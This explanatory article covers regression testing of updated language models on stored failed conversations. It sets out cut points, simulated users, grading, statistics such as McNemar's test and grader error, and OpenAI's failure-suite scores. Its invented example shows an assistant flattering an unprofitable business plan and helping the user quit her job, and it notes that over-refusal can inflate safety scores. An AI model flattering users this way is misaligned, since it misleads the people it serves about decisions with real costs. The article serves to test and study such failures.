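# Testing updated language models on conversations that earlier versions handled badly

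## How a failed conversation becomes a repeatable test

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, are updated often. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) drew on four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026 alone. A new version can be better than the old one in most respects but worse in others, and a behaviour that has become worse is called a regression. One way to look for regressions is to keep conversations that an earlier model handled badly and test the new version on them. Developers cut each conversation off just before a reply from the old version, have the new version write that reply instead, and compare the two. The stored conversations are called a failure suite, and the new version being tested, which has not yet been released or adopted, is called the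 candidate model.

The practice of turning failures into repeatable tests comes from ordinary software development. A programmer who fixes a bug commonly writes a small test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, then reruns it after every later change. The developers of SQLite, a widely deployed database library, do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added test cases that would expose it, and they have accumulated thousands of tests this way over the years. These tests are useful because old bugs do return. Someone may overwrite a fix with an older copy of the file, or the fix may have covered only the narrow case in which the bug first appeared.

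A database query should return the same correct answer every time, but a language model picks its words partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) found that even in classification, where a model only has to choose a label, the choice often flipped at temperatures above zero. A test can then pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed, which engineers call flakiness. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) write that the same prompt never gets exactly the same answer twice, and they doubt that traditional regression tools suit such a system.

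Some models give nearly the same reply each time they are run on the same prompt. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation from Microsoft, measured almost no variation between repeated runs of Llama 3.1 70B and a few other models, but plenty in Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of GPT-4. Even without randomness, a test that requires exact wording would not work on an updated model. There are many good ways to tell someone that her business will not pay her rent, and a new model will rarely choose the same words as the old one. The test has to check some property of the reply that does not depend on its exact wording.

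### Finding the failure

An invented example has five turns, each consisting of one user message and the reply to it. A woman tells an assistant that she wants to sell houseplants by post, sending each subscriber one box a month, and asks for its first impression. The assistant says it likes the idea and asks about costs. She answers that each box will sell for $30 and cost her $26 in plants, packing and postage, and that she hopes for 500 subscribers within a year. The assistant correctly calculates that she would keep $4 a box. In her third message, she says that she has $40,000 in savings and is ready to leave her job, and asks whether the plan is strong enough.

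The assistant goes wrong here by calling the plan brilliant and ready to launch, without mentioning that 500 subscribers at $4 each bring in $2,000 a month before she pays for advertising or pays herself. She replies that this was just what she needed to hear and asks for help with a resignation letter, which the assistant drafts. In the fifth turn she mentions that her husband doubts the figures, and the assistant tells her that founders often face doubt.

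Somebody has to notice a failed conversation before it can become a test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends that developers look in their bug tracker and support queue, and suggests that 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures are enough to begin with. Thumbs-down ratings are another source, but Anthropic warns that few users give feedback, that those who do are self-selected and tend to report severe problems, and that they rarely explain what went wrong. Ratings are also a poor way to find flattery, because a flattered user may well leave happy, as the woman with the houseplants did, and press thumbs-up.

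So teams also search their logs. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Conversations* (Abdallah, 2025), a guide published by the tool vendor Langfuse, advises reading conversations by hand and using a language model as a filter only once the failure pattern is certain. Reading comes first because an automated monitor finds the kinds of failure that its author thought to describe. Test cases also come from reviews of serious incidents and from deliberate attacks. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that testers try to break an assistant and turn selected successful attacks into permanent test cases. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes replayable tests at Descript, a maker of video-editing software. The tests are built from real user projects, and signals of user dissatisfaction guide the work. Zhu and Arasanipalai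 report that the tests return results within six hours of a model change.

Personal data must be removed before a conversation goes into the suite. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT traffic, they used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, excluded Temporary Chats and enterprise accounts, and automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifying details. In the houseplant case, the woman's name and town can be removed, but the $30 and the $26 have to stay because without them nobody can tell whether the praise was deserved.

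### Where to cut

Next the team picks the cut point, the place where it truncates the stored conversation. The remaining part, called the prefix, ends with a user message so that the candidate model has something to answer. Cutting the same conversation at different points tests different things.

A test that cuts the conversation after the opening message gives the candidate only the houseplant idea and the request for a first impression. The candidate's reply shows whether it starts toward the same failure by gushing about the idea before it has any figures, or asks for them. The early cut is a weak test for this particular failure because the old model's opening reply was acceptable and the awkward numbers had not come up yet.

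The developer cuts the conversation just before the first bad reply, so the candidate model still has the facts it needs, including the price, the cost, the $4, the savings and the job. The history includes the old model's two sound replies and leaves out its praise. The developer then checks whether the candidate repeats the error. Abdallah calls this N+1 evaluation, because the developer keeps the conversation up to turn N and scores the next reply. In the guide's example, a user tells a cooking assistant about their high blood pressure and a doctor's advice to eat less processed food, then asks for a loaded-nachos recipe, and the assistant gives one without comment. The developer saves the history without the recipe and scores new replies on whether they take account of the diet.

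Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) deliberately collected failures in a similar format for *Audio MultiChallenge*, a Scale AI benchmark for spoken assistants. Contributors talked to a voice model for three to eight turns until it made a verifiable mistake. Each tested model then received the same history and had to answer the last user message.

The remaining cut comes after the bad reply and the user's next message. The prefix contains the false praise, followed by the request for a resignation letter, and the candidate has to deal with a mistake it did not make. A good reply would say, before any letter, that the earlier verdict did not account for the margin. A model can be good at avoiding errors without being good at recovering from them, and vice versa. *MT-Eval* (2024) tested the same models on histories containing their own earlier replies and on histories containing reference replies,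 and found that accumulated errors often confused them. In some dialogues a model wrote one incorrect paragraph, kept carrying out new instructions on top of it, and scored badly to the end. The rates will have changed since early 2024, but the reason for testing the two cuts separately still holds.

### What the user would have said next

Feeding the candidate the user messages recorded after the error, one by one, mostly does not work, because the user wrote them in reply to the earlier model. Suppose the candidate, at the cut before the error, answers that $4 a box will not replace a salary. In the next recorded message, the user thanks the assistant for saying just what she needed to hear. Nobody would write that in reply to a warning, so the candidate's response to it shows how it handles a garbled transcript. Gosai and colleagues call this problem conversation drift, and avoided turn-by-turn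 replay because of it.

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured how often recorded questions become invalid when a model's answers replace the original ones in the conversation history. Across 100 question-and-answer conversations, 23% of the questions became invalid. In 44% of those cases, a word in the question no longer referred to anything. For example, the model failed to name a band's first song, and the next question was how "it" had fared. Another 39% no longer fitted the flow of the conversation, and in the remaining 17% the correct answer had changed. The model in that experiment only extracted short answers from a given passage. A model giving advice about leaving a job has far more room to diverge from the original answers, so the share of invalid questions is probably higher there, though Li and colleagues did not test conversations like that.

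The usual solution is to grade only a single reply. Every model then receives the same preceding conversation, so the replies can be compared directly. Williams and colleagues do this and call it a "single-turn approximation" that may miss how user and model adapt to each other over several turns. They report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own method, and it concerns estimates of how often misbehaviour occurs across many conversations. It leaves largely open whether grading one reply would catch a model that becomes slightly more flattering with each turn, without any single reply looking terrible.

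Some older evidence suggests that fixed histories can mislead. Li and colleagues had people converse live with four question-answering systems, and found that BERT answered 82.6% of questions correctly and GraphFlow 81.0%. On recorded histories, GraphFlow scored higher than BERT, by 64.9 to 63.2 on a measure of word overlap. The gaps are small, and both methods produced the same order on questions that the passage could answer, so the result justifies little more than caution about close rankings.

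The alternative is to simulate the user. A second language model plays the woman from a written brief, which says that she is hopeful, gives figures when asked, and wants approval. The conversation can then continue however the candidate responds, and Anthropic notes that tests of conversational assistants often need a simulated user. The drawback is that simulated conversations are less realistic. They are synthetic, as Abdallah concedes, and they are only as good as the brief. If the simulated woman gives up her plan at the first mild objection, the candidate doesn't face the pressure that made the old model give in.

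The simulation can be stricter when the user's side consists of facts. *MDDial* (2023) is a set of dialogues between patients and doctors. When the model asks about a symptom, the test program looks up whether the patient has it and gives a matching answer, instead of replaying what the recorded patient said. This method doesn't work for a hopeful founder's reaction to bad news, which isn't a fact the program can look up.

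Researchers can also replay the recorded user messages unchanged and limit their claims to what the replay can show. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes the assistant's earlier replies, keeps the user's messages as they were, and measures the effect on the final outcome. It states that the results exclude any effect of the user responding differently. That limit is fair in a study of how a model's own history affects it, but a decision about whether to release a model also depends on how users would respond.

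### Settings, then fresh replies

A repeatable test needs the prefix, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message) and settings such as temperature that the old model ran with. If the assistant searched the web or opened files, the record should also include the results. Zhou would rerun a suite whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or the body of documents changes, and the same items should be stored with the test.

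When the candidate model runs with the old system prompt, a difference in the replies comes from the model. But developers often rewrite their prompts for a new model, and *Eureka* points to poorly understood interactions between existing prompts and model updates. A team that wants to know what its users will see also has to run the candidate with the new prompt, which adds little cost.

Then comes resampling: the candidate writes a fresh reply to the stored prefix, and preferably several, since one draw may be lucky.

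### Grading

The grader is whoever or whatever labels a reply as acceptable or not, whether a person, a rule or another language model. The crudest rule is exact match with a reference answer. It is easy to run and objective, and Ueno and colleagues list it for question answering and for extracting names and figures from text. Even in those tasks, it can reject good answers. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…. The score was 95% after this and other faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it. Exact match would not work for the houseplant reply, since hardly any two good answers would agree word for word.

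Fixed rules check for a phrase, a number or a format. They work acceptably for refusals, which tend to follow recognisable patterns. A rule for the houseplant case might require the reply to mention "$4" or "margin". That rule would pass a reply that promises "a healthy $4 margin on every box" but fail one that describes the margin in other words, such as "you would keep thirteen cents of every dollar".

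A written rubric gets closer to what the team cares about. Someone breaks the ideal reply into yes-or-no items, and a language model checks the new reply against each one. Does the reply say that the profit per box is small? Does it connect that profit to the salary she would give up? Does it avoid calling the plan ready to launch? Gosai and colleagues wrote 1,712 such items for 452 conversations in their benchmark, and they report that their language-model judge agreed with human evaluators 93% of the time.

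The pass rate also depends on how the item results are combined. Gosai and colleagues pass a reply only if it satisfies every item. Their top-scoring model in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, met 82.5% of the items in an average conversation, but the same replies passed in 54.7% of the conversations.

Rubrics go wrong when they are vague. Anthropic considers a test case sound if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Over-praise makes that standard harder to meet, because people disagree about where encouragement becomes over-praise. Anthropic's guide recommends using a separate judge for each dimension, letting judges answer "Unknown", and regularly checking their verdicts against those of human experts.

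In a side-by-side comparison, the grader sees the old and new replies and picks the better one, so nobody has to define a line between pass and fail. This suits failures that are a matter of degree, and it can detect a small improvement that a pass-or-fail rubric would miss. But the new reply can win and still be flattering, and a grader with no instructions about honesty may prefer whichever reply is warmer. For flattery, a rubric is the safer main measure, with preference as a supplement.

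A test suite for over-praise needs some good business plans as well as bad ones. If every stored plan is bad, a model that disparages everything gets full marks, and no grader can fix that. Anthropic faced the same problem when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai, and had to include both questions that needed a search and questions the model should answer without one.

### Comparing with the old model

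The old model should generate a new reply to each prefix, and the same grader should score both models' replies. Using the old model's stored replies would bias the comparison, because the team chose them for being bad. The team then compares the scores case by case to find conversations that the new model handles worse. *Eureka* reports two figures for an update: progress, the percentage of examples on which the new version is better, and regress, the percentage on which it is worse. A model can improve overall and still regress on many examples. Suppose the old model passes 120 of 200 conversations collected over several versions, and the new model passes 140. The net gain of 20 could consist of 35 conversations that only the new model passes and 15 that only the old model passes.

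Anthropic separates capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and give developers something to improve, from regression tests, which a model should pass nearly every time. The houseplant conversation starts as a capability test because the current model fails it. Once a later model handles it reliably, it moves to the regression set, where a failure means something has broken.

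## What selection and chance do to the results

A conversation enters a failure suite because a model answered it badly once, and some of those bad answers were due to chance. A second run will therefore go better on average, even if the model hasn't changed.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prefixes. The model's reply fails 0.1% of the time on 99,000 of them and 20% of the time on the other 1,000. The developer runs the model once on every prefix and keeps the ones where it failed, which are about 99 easy prefixes (99,000 × 0.001) and 200 hard ones (1,000 × 0.2). When the developer runs the same model again on these 299 or so cases, the easy ones produce 0.1 failures on average and the hard ones produce 40. Only about 13% of the replies fail this time, so about 259 cases look fixed although the model hasn't changed.

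Statisticians call this regression to the mean, where "regression" doesn't mean that a model got worse. All the stored replies in the suite failed, so a team that compares a candidate with them would report a fall in failures from 100% to 13%, even if the candidate is no better than the old model. If the team reruns the old model as a control, both models fail 13% of the time, and the comparison shows no improvement.

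In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) measured the same effect in real test results. Coding agents attempted tasks with and without a "skill", which is a folder of instructions, with at most three runs each way. Zhang and Long used some of the runs to pick the combinations of agent and task in which the skill seemed to do harm, then checked those combinations in runs they had set aside. The average loss was 56.2 percentage points in the runs used for picking and 9.9 points in the runs set aside. The 95% interval for the second figure is 2.7 to 16.8 points, so luck does not explain the whole loss. The study compared agents with and without skills, not old and new models, but picking cases by a bad run has the same effect in both comparisons.

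The bias also arises when a team uses the suite to choose between options. Zhang and Long tried a rule that used or skipped the skill depending on which had scored better in the recorded runs. The rule scored 5.2 points higher than always using the skill on those same runs, but 1.6 points lower on runs not used to make the choice. Likewise, a developer who tries ten system prompts on a failure suite and keeps the best one should score that prompt on new replies.

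The rerun of the old model can also differ from the stored replies because the test set-up may not match the live product. In a suite made up of failures, this effect is mixed with luck. Williams and colleagues measured it separately by rerunning GPT-5.4 on a random sample of its own recent conversations. Those conversations were not chosen for their failures, so a gap between the failure rates in the rerun and in live use pointed to the set-up.

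### A regression outside the suite

Rerunning the old model corrects for luck but does not help detect failures in conversations that the suite hardly covers. Suppose a new version fails on the 99,000 easy prefixes 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, and is unchanged on the hard ones. The expected number of failures rises from 299 to 695 across all 100,000 prefixes, but only from 40.1 to 40.5 in the suite. Chance alone moves the suite's count by five or six from one run to the next, so nobody would notice an increase of 0.4.

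The suite can even show an improvement when the new version fails more often overall. If the new version also halves the failure rate on the hard prefixes, from 20% to 10%, failures in the suite fall from 40 to about 20, while failures over the whole set double to about 595. To test whether real suites mislead developers this badly, Williams and colleagues compared predictions with misbehaviour after release.

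One remedy is to add conversations that the old model handled well to the suite. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system for retraining small language models, pairs each failure set with a regression set of passing cases. The regression set is 30% to 100% as large as the failure set and covers the different kinds of input the model already handles. This would catch a new version that had lost a whole skill. It would not catch the regression in the example, because expected failures among 299 randomly chosen passing cases would rise only from about 0.8 to about 2. Detecting a rare failure spread across ordinary use takes a larger sample, such as 10,000 random prefixes, where failures would rise from about 30 to about 70.

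### How many replies, and how many cases

A model that fails on a prefix 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing a single run. Its chance of passing n independent runs is 0.8 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 14. A developer who wants at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure therefore needs 14 replies to that prefix.

When n independent runs show no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the usual 95% upper bound, and it comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. The rate could be as high as about 20% after 14 runs without a failure, and 1% after 300.

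Repeated runs cannot fully replace additional cases. Suppose a model answers 300 cases ten times each without a failure. The 3,000 clean runs put the average failure rate on those 300 cases below about 0.1%. But a fault that occurs on every run of 1% of similar conversations would have a 5% chance of being absent from all 300 cases, and running each case ten times does not lower that chance.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests, found that a single run gave the wrong label for 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three replies per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Those figures are averages over the study's prompts, and a failure suite probably needs more replies per prompt because it collects borderline cases. In the invented example, hard prefixes make up 1% of the original set but two-thirds of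 the suite.

A team that only wants to know whether the suite's overall score has changed needs fewer replies per case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, separates the uncertainty in an average score into two sources, the choice of cases and the randomness of the replies. With n cases and K replies to each, the variance of the average is (V + s/K)/n, where V is the variance between cases and s is the average variance among replies to the same case. Only the s/K term shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, where pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two replies per case cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds.

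Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference between two models that a test is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% rate of false alarms, it is

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n]

Here ω² is how much the true gap between the models varies from case to case, and σ² is the randomness of each model's replies. In a worked example with 198 cases, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 percentage points with one reply per case and 7.5 points with ten. On the same assumptions, a suite of 50 cases with one reply each could detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Fifty cases is the upper end of what Anthropic's guide suggests for a start, and it's enough to find glaring faults but not to decide between two similar versions.

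Miller advises against removing the noise by setting the temperature to zero, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. The exception is when the team wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model gets a true-or-false question right 80% of the time. At temperature zero it would choose the likelier answer every time, so the test would miss a failure that one user in five sees.

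### Counting the cases that flip

The 200 conversations from the earlier comparison, of which the old model passed 120 and the new model 140, can now serve to test whether a gain of 20 is more than luck. The four possible outcomes were:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 105 | 15 |
| Old model fails | 35 | 45 |

The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the disagreements matter in a comparison like this. The 105 cases that both models pass and the 45 that both fail don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between the counts of the two kinds of flip, divided by their sum: (35 − 15)²/50 = 8. The exact p-value is the probability that 50 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly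 as 35 to 15. It is about 0.7%, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

The totals alone would not have shown how strong the evidence was. If 60 cases had improved and 40 had become worse, the old model would still have passed 120 and the new one 140. But a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 5.7% of the time, so the evidence would be much weaker.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), published before chatbots were common, measured "negative flips", cases that the old version of a model got right and the new one got wrong. It found that these flips could occur merely because the two models' training had started from different random numbers.

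*When LLMs get significantly worse*, an Amazon paper by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), proposes a one-sided version of McNemar's test. When they reran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. They attribute such changes to rounding errors in the computation, which can change an answer even at temperature zero. They also tested a compressed copy that stores numbers in 8 bits. Its accuracy was almost identical to the original's (42.48% against 42.43%), but 1,095 answers had become wrong and 1,106 had become right.

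Another compressed variant had nearly the same number of flips, but 1,241 were for the worse and 1,042 for the better. Its accuracy was only 0.79 points lower, but the p-value was about 0.00002. The imbalance between the two directions is therefore a much better indicator of whether a model has deteriorated than the number of flips alone.

A single case that flips between pass and fail is also weak evidence of a real change. In the invented suite of 299 cases, two runs of the unchanged model would disagree on about 64 cases by chance, with 32 appearing to get worse and 32 appearing to get better. Before calling a case a regression, the developer should get several fresh replies to it from both models and leave out the run that drew attention to it.

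When each model gives several replies per case, the team calculates the share of each model's replies that pass on each case, subtracts one share from the other, and averages the differences across cases. The standard error, which measures how much that average would vary by chance, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of cases. Miller warns against treating all the replies as independent observations, which would make the result look more precise than it is.

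Since only flips carry information, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which the result never changed. The remaining questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips in one compressed variant, so removing the others lost 356 flips. This trimming saves a lot of computing when the candidate is a compressed copy of the same model, but it is riskier for a newly trained model, which may fail on the cases that its predecessor always passed.

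### Near-copies and many categories

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but cases in a failure suite often aren't. One incident can produce dozens of similar complaints, and a team may make several cases by cutting one conversation at different points. Suppose 24 of the 35 improvements in the 200-case example were variations on the houseplant conversation, all fixed by the same change in the model. If the team counts them as one, there are 12 improvements against 15 cases that became worse, and the results no longer favor the new model.

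Near-copies usually differ in some way, so collapsing each group into one case can discard information. The usual alternative is a clustered standard error, which is larger when results within a group are more strongly correlated. Miller calculated it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a school mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

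Splitting a suite into categories also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a team tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Williams and colleagues did this when they looked for up to ten possible new types of misbehaviour. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice testing, counted the questions that each method broke and fixed, and used Holm's correction for its 36 comparisons. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 36, the next smallest with 5% divided by 35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

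A less strict approach limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a test flags. Zhang and Long set that share at 10% for 83 tasks. They found 26 significant improvements from skills and no significant losses, although 17 tasks had a negative average. Of those 17 tasks, 13 appeared in two batches of runs, and 8 of the 13 had a loss in one batch and a gain in the other. Zhang and Long do not conclude that skills are harmless, because they estimate that three runs per condition would reliably detect only a loss of more than about 24 points on a task. Ten runs would lower that threshold to about 13 points.

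Pooling the categories avoids most of this but can hide a problem in one of them. One of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested had 577 flips for the worse and 549 for the better overall, which is unremarkable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it had 17 for the worse and 4 for the better. A test for the largest drop in any category, which accounts for the number of categories, gave a p-value of 1.4%. They suggest running both kinds of test along with a third that combines the p-values, and accept that the overall rate of false alarms can then reach 15%. This seems sensible for a failure suite, because a false alarm means generating some extra replies for the category in question, while a missed regression reaches users.

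### When the grader makes mistakes

All of this arithmetic takes the labels as correct. If a grader catches a share q₁ of real failures and correctly passes a share q₀ of acceptable replies, then a model with a true failure rate θ gets a graded rate of

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this relation for language models used as graders. When two models are compared, the last term cancels, and the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, which makes this factor 0.6. If the old model really fails 40% of the time and the new one 10%, this grader would report failure rates of 34% and 16%, so the 30-point improvement would appear as 18 points.

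That is the harmless case, in which the grader has the same error rates for both models. Suppose instead that both models fail 40% of the time, but the new model's flattery is subtler, so the grader misses 60% of its failures, compared with 30% of the old model's. The graded failure rates are then 34% for the old model and 22% for the new one, a 12-point improvement that did not happen. Changing the grader between versions can also create a false improvement, which is why Williams and colleagues recomputed older GPT-5 scores after a grader change.

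To recover the true rate, the team can solve the formula for θ, but it first has to estimate the grader's error rates by having people label a sample of replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one such sample for several models assumes that the grader behaves the same way on all of them. For a failure suite, it is safer to label replies from both the old and the new model. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak grader. When q₀ + q₁ − 1 is only 0.1, a one-point error in the graded rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

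The 3/n rule also sets too low a limit on the failure rate when the grader misses failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for customer-transaction agents in live use that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader misses four failures in five, 300 replies without a flagged failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, not 1%. Without human labels, the team would not know how many failures the grader misses, so it could not use those 300 replies to put any limit on the true rate.

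*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false alarms matter more when failures are rare. In the example of 100,000 prefixes, a grader that wrongly flagged just 1% of acceptable replies would add about 997 false failures to the 299 real ones. More than three-quarters of the suite would then be conversations that the old model had handled properly. If the grader's mistakes were random, nearly all of these conversations would pass on the next run, and the unchanged model would seem to have improved even more.

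## OpenAI's benchmark of conversations its models handled badly

When OpenAI releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the safety tests it ran. The cards for its GPT-5 and GPT-6 models include scores on a failure suite that OpenAI calls the Production Benchmarks or, more recently, Challenging Prompts. The suite tests whether a model writes things that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as instructions for a violent crime or sexual content about minors. OpenAI itself chooses the conversations, writes the policies, runs the models and grades the replies.

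The suite replaced OpenAI's Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, on which recent models scored almost perfectly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the older test as saturated because it no longer registered small changes between models. OpenAI first introduced the harder suite with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and reported GPT-5's results on it in August 2025. Both sets cover several languages, but the conversations in the new one run to many turns.

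OpenAI built the new set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses" (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), so it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that scores 0.80 failed on a fifth of these difficult conversations, and its failure rate in ordinary use could be a tiny fraction of that. Williams and colleagues tested whether the scores at least rise and fall with misbehaviour after release.

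OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the prefixes are typically very long and that their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. In the houseplant example, this means OpenAI would usually cut the conversation after the error rather than before it. The candidate model may have to change course after the assistant has agreed with a user's delusion for twenty messages.

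### What counts as a pass

The main metric, not_unsafe, is the share of replies that contain nothing disallowed under the relevant policy. Language models grade the replies, and OpenAI does not report the graders' error rates alongside the scores.

This standard is looser than the rule for choosing cases, since a reply can be far from ideal without breaking a policy. That may be one reason GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.990 on requests about nonviolent crime, even though the suite was built from poor replies. The metric also doesn't penalize excessive refusal, which OpenAI measures separately, so a model that refused every request would score 1.000 in every category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It cautions that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, may have scored high on another safety test partly because it tends to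 refuse more broadly. The card also renames the benchmark's metric "safe completion rate" and extends it to the model's actions as well as its words.

OpenAI has another failure suite made up of conversations that users flagged for factual errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's individual claims on this set were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims in each reply, so it had more chances to get one wrong.

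### GPT-5 and the October extension

The faster of the two main GPT-5 models, gpt-5-main, did worse than its predecessor GPT-4o in several categories. OpenAI attributed the declines in non-violent hate, threatening harassment and sexual content about minors to noise, but called those in threatening hate and sexual exploitation statistically significant. For threatening hate, it noted that its o4-mini model scored about as low, at 0.724. For sexual exploitation, its researchers read the replies and judged that they broke policy but were of low severity. OpenAI released the model and promised improvements, particularly in these two categories.

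In October 2025, OpenAI compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the version it had deployed on 3 October:

| Category | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Sexual, exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
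| Illicit, violent | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Illicit, nonviolent | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

Of the two August targets, sexual exploitation improved a good deal over those seven weeks and threatening hate hardly moved.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, which was mainly about users in distress. The new mental health category covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance category covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

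OpenAI ran the new categories on the August version retrospectively. If the August version wrote fresh replies for this, bad luck in the original conversations does not explain its low scores. But the choice of cases can still favour the newer model. Suppose two models each consistently fail on 10% of conversations, with no overlap between the two sets. On a suite made from the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second 100%, although they are equally good overall. The August version was probably among the "existing models" that supplied the cases, so some of the newer model's gain may come from how the cases were chosen.

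OpenAI also reports that the update reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. This is a smaller reduction than on the suite, where failures fell by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. The two sets of figures use different standards, but the smaller one is the safer guide to how much users benefited.

OpenAI reported in November that GPT-5.1 Instant scored higher than the August version in every category but slightly lower than the October version on mental health, emotional reliance, violent content and sexual content. Early live tests also suggested a decline on emotional reliance but an improvement on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating.

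### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI reported light regressions in harassment, hateful language and sexual content for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the other model in the November release, and said it was working on them. GPT-5.2 followed a month later, along with OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. The table below shows how successive Thinking models scored in three categories. The first four columns of scores come from the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which covers a large model, Sol, and two smaller ones, Terra and Luna.

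| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Violence, renamed gore | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 |

Results in the hate category improved sharply with GPT-5.2, so the regression OpenAI had acknowledged in November seems to have been temporary. Results in the self-harm category improved until GPT-5.4 and then declined. OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.5 that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant", but did not name the exceptions.

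The tables list no case counts, which makes such statements hard to check. The programmer Simon Willison called the GPT-5.1 card "somewhat frustrating", pointing to its use of this internal benchmark. But readers can infer the size of some categories from the scores. Every extremism score in the April, July and August 2026 cards is a multiple of 1/53, rounded to three decimal places: 0.906 is 48/53, 0.925 is 49/53 and 0.981 is 52/53. The category therefore probably has 53 conversations. The gore scores in the April and July cards likewise fit a set of 65.

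GPT-5.4 scored 1.000 on extremism and GPT-5.5 scored 0.925, a drop that probably amounts to only four of the category's 53 conversations. If each model wrote one reply per conversation, four changes for the worse and none for the better give a p-value of 12.5% on the exact test from the previous section. Getting below 5% would take at least six changes, all for the worse, which is a drop of 11 percentage points. A model could therefore become noticeably worse on extremism without a statistically significant drop, so the lack of one is weak reassurance.

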